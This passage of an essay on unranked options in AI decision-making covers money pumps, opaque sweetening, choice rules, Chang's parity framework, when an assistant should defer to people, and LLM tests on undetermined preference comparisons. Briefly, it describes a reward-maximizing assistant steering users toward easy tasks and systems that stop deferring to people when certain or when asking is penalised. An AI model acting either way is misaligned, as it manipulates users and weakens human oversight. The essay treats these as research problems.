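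1. The agent holds a Lisbon room with breakfast (A+).
2. A trader offers a Barcelona room (B) in exchange. The two are unranked, so the agent may accept.
3. The trader then offers the same Lisbon room without breakfast (A) in exchange for the Barcelona room. These are unranked too, so the agent may accept again.

The traveller has now lost breakfast and gained nothing. This can't happen to an agent that follows a complete ranking. If it considers Barcelona at least as good as Lisbon with breakfast, it must consider Barcelona better than Lisbon without breakfast, so it will refuse the second swap.

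The agent's preferences permit these swaps but don't require them. Someone with cyclic preferences is worse off, because they want each trade. If the booking agent flips a coin at each offer, it loses the breakfast a quarter of the time. That is still a poor result for the traveller, so a defender of incomplete preferences needs to explain how the agent can avoid it.

The usual answer is that the agent should remember which options it has turned down. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in 2023 that the argument depends on how agents may choose in a series of trades, and that an agent is safe if it never accepts something worse than an option it turned down earlier. The booking agent would refuse the Lisbon room without breakfast because it had already given up the one with breakfast. According to Tan and colleagues, Sami Petersen then developed this idea into a formal rule that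 protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. The rule excludes only the room without breakfast. The agent may still keep the Barcelona room or swap back to the original one, so it doesn't have to rank the two cities.

Gustafsson relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose now depends only on the choices still ahead. An agent holding the Barcelona room must then treat the last offer the same way whether or not it gave up a breakfast earlier. Tan and colleagues think Thornley's and Petersen's work gives strong reason to doubt the principle. The principle does seem implausible for an agent acting on someone's behalf, since a traveller would expect the agent to remember giving up a breakfast an hour ago.

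However, the memory rule fails if two copies of the agent handle the two swaps in separate sessions with no shared record, because neither will notice anything wrong. The developer could keep a common log or give every copy the same tie-breaker, such as scoring unranked options with the middle weight from the permissible range. Tan and colleagues report that many decision theorists require only that preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that at least one complete ranking agrees with every preference the agent has. An agent that settles open cases by following one such ranking can't lose the breakfast, even without memory. The need to act is therefore a reason for developers to use a complete ranking as a tie-breaker, but not a reason to think that the ranking is correct.

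Some researchers propose deliberately leaving gaps in a system's own preferences. An assistant that maximizes its total reward over time, and is rewarded for whatever tasks its user sets, has an incentive to steer the user towards tasks that are easy to do well. Tan and colleagues build on Thornley's proposal for agents that neither seek nor avoid being shut down. Their assistant would rank two courses of events only if both contained the same tasks at the same times. It would try to do each task well but have no preference about which task came next. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build such a system at scale.

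### When the outcome is uncertain

Unranked options raise a further problem when nobody knows which option will lead to which result. In *Take the Sugar* (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare discusses a puzzle now known as opaque sweetening. In a holiday version, a coin toss has decided which of two sealed envelopes contains a week in Lisbon and which contains a week in Barcelona. Someone then attaches a breakfast voucher to the left envelope. The puzzle is whether a traveller who can't rank the two cities should take that envelope.

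It seems obvious that the traveller should choose the left envelope, since both offer an even chance of each city and only the left one comes with breakfast. But if the traveller could look inside, they would see either Lisbon with breakfast on the left and Barcelona on the right, or Barcelona with breakfast on the left and Lisbon on the right. Breakfast isn't enough to settle either choice, so the traveller knows in advance that they wouldn't prefer the left envelope once they had seen the contents.

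A set of utility functions resolves the puzzle in favour of the voucher. For example, one function could score Lisbon 2 and Barcelona 0, another could score Lisbon 0 and Barcelona 2, and both could add 0.1 for breakfast.

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Left envelope, on average | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Right envelope, on average | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| If Lisbon is on the left: left against right | 2.1 against 0 | 0.1 against 2 |
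| If Barcelona is on the left: left against right | 0.1 against 2 | 2.1 against 0 |

Both functions give the left envelope the higher average, so it is better by the unanimity rule, even though the functions differ on each of the two possible results. Anyone who accepts the conditions of the multi-utility theorem has to take the voucher, because under independence, improving one possible result of a gamble improves the gamble.

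The argument from looking inside is weaker than it first appears. It shows that taking the right-hand envelope wouldn't be a mistake about the cities, but it gives the traveller no reason to prefer that envelope. The voucher is a reason to prefer the left-hand one. Requiring agreement about every possible result would also leave a system with very few preferences. Most actions have uncertain consequences, and if values could conflict in each possible outcome, the system could never prefer the action with better prospects.

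### Rules for choosing

Benavoli and colleagues mention evidence that people often choose in two stages. They first discard any option that is worse than another, then choose from the rest using a second criterion, which is sometimes partly random. A system could do the same, but its developer would have to decide what counts as acceptable after the first stage.

The two obvious definitions of "acceptable" can disagree. An option could count as acceptable if no other option beats it at every permissible weight, or only if it has the highest total at some permissible weight. In the earlier example, the weight on usefulness is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the scores for usefulness and comfort are (8, 4) for the blunt answer and (4, 8) for the warm one. Suppose a third, balanced answer scores 5.9 on both. It is acceptable under the first definition, because neither of the other answers beats it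 at every permissible weight. It is unacceptable under the second, because its total is always 5.9 and at any weight at least one of the others totals 6 or more.

A coin flip between the blunt and warm answers averages exactly 6 at every permissible weight. By the reasoning about envelopes, flipping is therefore better than giving the balanced answer, although neither the blunt nor the warm answer is better than the balanced one. Developers shouldn't rely on this when the difference is only 0.1 and the scores are rough, and a user may reasonably prefer a balanced answer to a gamble. If the balanced answer scored 6.1 on both criteria, it would be acceptable under either definition.

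A system could use any of several rules for the second stage. The table shows the result of applying each rule to a thousand people who face the same unranked choice, such as whether to move home to care for a parent or keep a job abroad.

| Rule | What the thousand people get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the reward model's score | Nearly all may get the same recommendation | A slight lean among annotators decides for everyone |
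| Pick by a fixed habit, such as the first option listed | All get the same recommendation if they list the options in the same order | The habit has nothing to do with their lives |
| Randomise | About half get each recommendation | Nobody can explain why one person got theirs |
| Show the alternatives | Everyone sees both, with their advantages | Order and wording may still sway people |
| Ask what matters most to them | Recommendations follow each person's priorities | It takes time, and some people can't say |

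Whether an arbitrary pick is appropriate depends on how much is at stake. Wang considers one entirely appropriate for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, but not for the student in Jean-Paul Sartre's example, who must either join the Free French forces against the Nazis or stay with his elderly mother. The stakes mattered in the same way to Reuter and Messerli's participants.

Randomising is fast and takes little computation, and Wang adds that it may be fairer. However, it breaks the link between an agent's internal states and its actions, which partly releases the agent from responsibility for the result. This matters more if we want to hold AI systems accountable for their choices, an idea most philosophers seem to doubt. Randomising also depends on a first stage that correctly removes options that are clearly worse than others. A system that picks at random among all its options, including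 a misspelt answer when the corrected one is available, will often make mistakes.

For a chatbot, showing the alternatives is often the best rule, because the user will make the final decision anyway. It works less well with many options. A traveller doesn't want to read about 40 hotels, and whichever three the system shows first will have an advantage.

### Bringing people in at hard choices

Ruth Chang's proposed Parity Framework would have AI systems recognise when options are on a par and leave those choices to people. In *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, the interviewer suggested that a system which can't recognise hard choices would still get the easy ones right. Chang compared such a system to well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor, marry a particular person or move to a particular city. None of these choices has to be bad,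 but a child who always obeys becomes the person the parents had in mind. Chang thinks it would be worse to let AI play the parents' role.

Once the system has presented the choice, the person can commit to one option, which on Chang's view creates a new reason in its favour. They can also drift, taking the path of least resistance without committing to it. Chang told Cherwell that drifting would be a shame, and that machines can't make commitments for us. Even a perfect prediction of what someone would commit to wouldn't be enough, because the person would not yet have committed.

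The system should respond differently to commitment and drift. If a user commits to putting usefulness before comfort, the system could narrow the permissible weight on usefulness from 0.4–0.6 to 0.5–0.6. The blunt answer would then tie with the warm one at 0.5 and beat it at every higher weight, so the system could give the blunt answer next time without asking. A user who only drifted towards the blunt answer has given the system no reason to change the weights. But both users click the same button, so a developer who trains on clicks would record every drift as a preference. The system could avoid this by asking whether it should remember the choice.

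Asking people makes sense even if Chang is wrong about parity. If the choice is hard because "better" is vague, the person who will live with the result is as good a judge as anyone of where to draw the line. If there is a hidden ranking, that person may know facts about their own life that the system doesn't. Chang also says that AI needs a fundamental change of architecture to allow for parity. This seems too strong, because a reward model would have to change very little to output several scores.

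Laitinen and Sahlgren worry in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* that parity would make training data far more complex. Mozart may be on a par in creativity with both Michelangelo and a slightly improved Michelangelo, even though the improved Michelangelo is better than the original. They conclude that developers would have to record parity as a feature of pairs, since it can't be derived from each artist's own features. The range of weights described earlier suggests otherwise, since it left answers unranked using only two scores for each.

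Wang objects to handing hard choices to people mainly because some systems make too many of them, too quickly. A self-driving car selects a path at every time step, weighing safety against comfort and progress. If it made ten such choices a second and one in a thousand were hard, it would interrupt the driver 36 times an hour, usually with no time for an answer. Wang sees similar problems in automated trading, healthcare and military systems, and thinks recognising hard choices matters most where decisions are neither very fast nor very frequent.

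People can sometimes decide in advance instead, as policymakers could with the simulated liver-transplant policies described earlier. The researchers' plots showed which policies were worse than another policy, and what policymakers would give up by choosing among the rest. Once people have compared the alternatives and chosen a policy, a computer can use it to rank patients in seconds. Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that designers or users are well placed to make a robot's hard choices beforehand. Their doubt seems justified for situations that nobody foresaw, but less so for a trade-off like distance against urgency, which arises every time a liver is allocated.

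Wang distinguishes resolving a hard choice from merely picking an option. A person resolves a hard choice by deliberating until they have a preference, and may revise what they want from life in the process. Wang argues that present AI systems can't do this, because even those that modify their own rewards do so under a higher-level procedure that people designed. Laitinen and Sahlgren similarly hold that robots can't create reasons by committing. This limitation may be a good thing, because a system that could revise its own goals might do so in ways that people don't want. Wang also notes that its decisions would probably become harder to explain.

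### When is it best to defer?

Benavoli and colleagues prove under what conditions a system has reason to let a person decide. They use a simple game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced. Suppose a booking agent has found a new hotel and can switch to it immediately, keep the existing booking, or defer to the traveller, who either allows the switch or stops it. The agent aims only to serve the traveller's preferences, which it must learn from their earlier choices.

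In the first case, the traveller has a single utility, and the agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the new hotel is 2 points better and a 40 per cent chance that it is 2 points worse. Switching gains 0.4 points on average, and keeping the booking gains nothing. If the traveller always recognises the better hotel, deferring to them gains 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 points, because they allow the switch only when it helps. If they are wrong one time in ten, deferring gains 1.0. If they are wrong four times in ten, it gains 0.4, the same as switching immediately.

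A certain agent has no such reason to defer. If it knows the new hotel is 2 points better, switching gains 2, while deferring to a traveller who errs one time in ten gains 1.8. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which an assistant learned from 30 noisy preferences. An assistant that kept only its best guess about the person's utility never deferred.

The result for unranked options replaces the single utility with several and compares actions by dominance. If the person is rational, deferring to them is never dominated, whether or not the system is certain of their utilities. If the person makes errors, deferring is always dominated when the system is certain, and may or may not be dominated when it is uncertain. Forced choices can make a rational person look error-prone, so they could lead the system to stop deferring to that person.

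When the two hotels are unranked, the guarantee for rational people doesn't favor deferring over switching immediately, because neither is dominated. A system allowed to take any undominated action could therefore switch without asking, in exactly the kind of case where Chang wants people involved. Benavoli and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the system takes no action when its own options are incomparable. This assumption is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

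The model also assumes that a person who can't rank the new hotel against the existing one will keep the existing one. That may suit hotel bookings, but it would always favour staying if applied to someone deciding whether to leave a job abroad.

The main results assume that asking carries no penalty. In the version with one utility, if there is any penalty, a system certain of the person's utility never defers, even to a rational person. An uncertain system defers only if the expected benefit outweighs the penalty. In the hotel example with a perfectly reliable traveller, asking is worth at most 0.8 points, the difference between 1.2 and 0.4. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value being consulted not to penalise a system's messages. The same advice could apply to annotators, since marking down every clarifying question would teach a model not to ask.

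### Do language models notice when a comparison is undetermined?

A system can only ask about a hard choice if it notices one. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested a related skill, recognising when someone's stated preferences don't settle a comparison. Suppose a person ranks four dishes from best to worst as pizza, sushi, burgers and tiramisu. This ranking doesn't determine whether they would prefer a meal of pizza and tiramisu to one of sushi and burgers, because the first meal contains both the best dish and the worst.

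Four models answered questions of this kind about lists of 50 items. In 0 to 20 per cent of cases, they correctly answered that they couldn't decide. In at least 80 per cent, they chose the bundle containing the highest-ranked item, usually without stating any assumption, even when that bundle contained only one item and the other contained 20. When one bundle was clearly better, they chose it 85 to 100 per cent of the time, so they could follow the task.

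Letting the models write and run programs didn't help with these comparisons, because the models built the same assumption into the code. Hosseini and colleagues also tried giving the models examples and telling them not to make assumptions, but neither worked reliably.

In another test, the question format had a large effect on accuracy. The researchers gave the models 150 comparisons among 100 items and asked which of two items the person preferred. The answer either followed from a chain of nine comparisons or did not follow from any chain. The models either answered freely or chose from a list that included "not enough information to decide". The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

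| Model | No answer follows, free response | No answer follows, multiple choice | An answer follows, free response | An answer follows, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

With multiple choice, every model recognised all the undetermined pairs, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to miss answers that it had previously found every time. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B did well on undetermined pairs partly because they stopped searching too early and declared pairs incomparable even when a chain existed. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro with multiple choice got both kinds of pair right. A developer who adds a "can't be ranked" option should also test the model on pairs that can be ranked, because the model may just learn to choose that option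 more often.

These tests concern missing information about preferences, not unranked options. The person who likes pizza most may have a firm but unstated preference between the two meals. But an assistant that fills such gaps without saying so is unlikely to notice when no preference exists. Models newer than these four may do better, although GPT-6.1 Sol had similar trouble in Pan and colleagues' tests.

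When preferences are structured, an ordinary program can quickly check whether a chain of comparisons connects two items, and could signal when the assistant should ask. Developers then don't have to rely on the language model's judgement. This is harder with free text, because the system first has to work out what the person's preferences are.

### Following the norms of a role

Tan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a good assistant, instead of trying to satisfy preferences. The people affected would negotiate those standards. A system can use these standards to decide how to act without determining which option is best. When two treatments involve different sacrifices, for example, a good doctor explains both and lets the patient decide. A medical chatbot could do the same without scoring the treatments.

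They would still allow a single reward for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, doing mathematics homework and planning travel. But planning travel can involve hard choices, and Wang's everyday example of one is choosing between two holiday cities. The type of task evidently doesn't tell a developer whether hard choices will come up, so even a narrow system may need a way to recognise them.

Wang objects that replacing preferences with the norms of a role doesn't remove the conflict, because those norms can also conflict and leave options unranked, as other values do. For example, a good assistant should be both candid and kind, so it still has to choose between the blunt and warm answers.

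Wang is right about norms of this kind, but a role can also include norms about procedure, such as "when candour and kindness conflict, ask which the user wants". This norm covers the cases that the other two leave open. Procedural norms can also conflict, for example when a user wants a quick reply and the assistant has a question to ask. These conflicts will often matter less than the original choice, and a rough rule about when to interrupt may be enough. Procedures may also be easier to negotiate than weights, because people who disagree about how much weight to give comfort can still agree that the assistant should ask.
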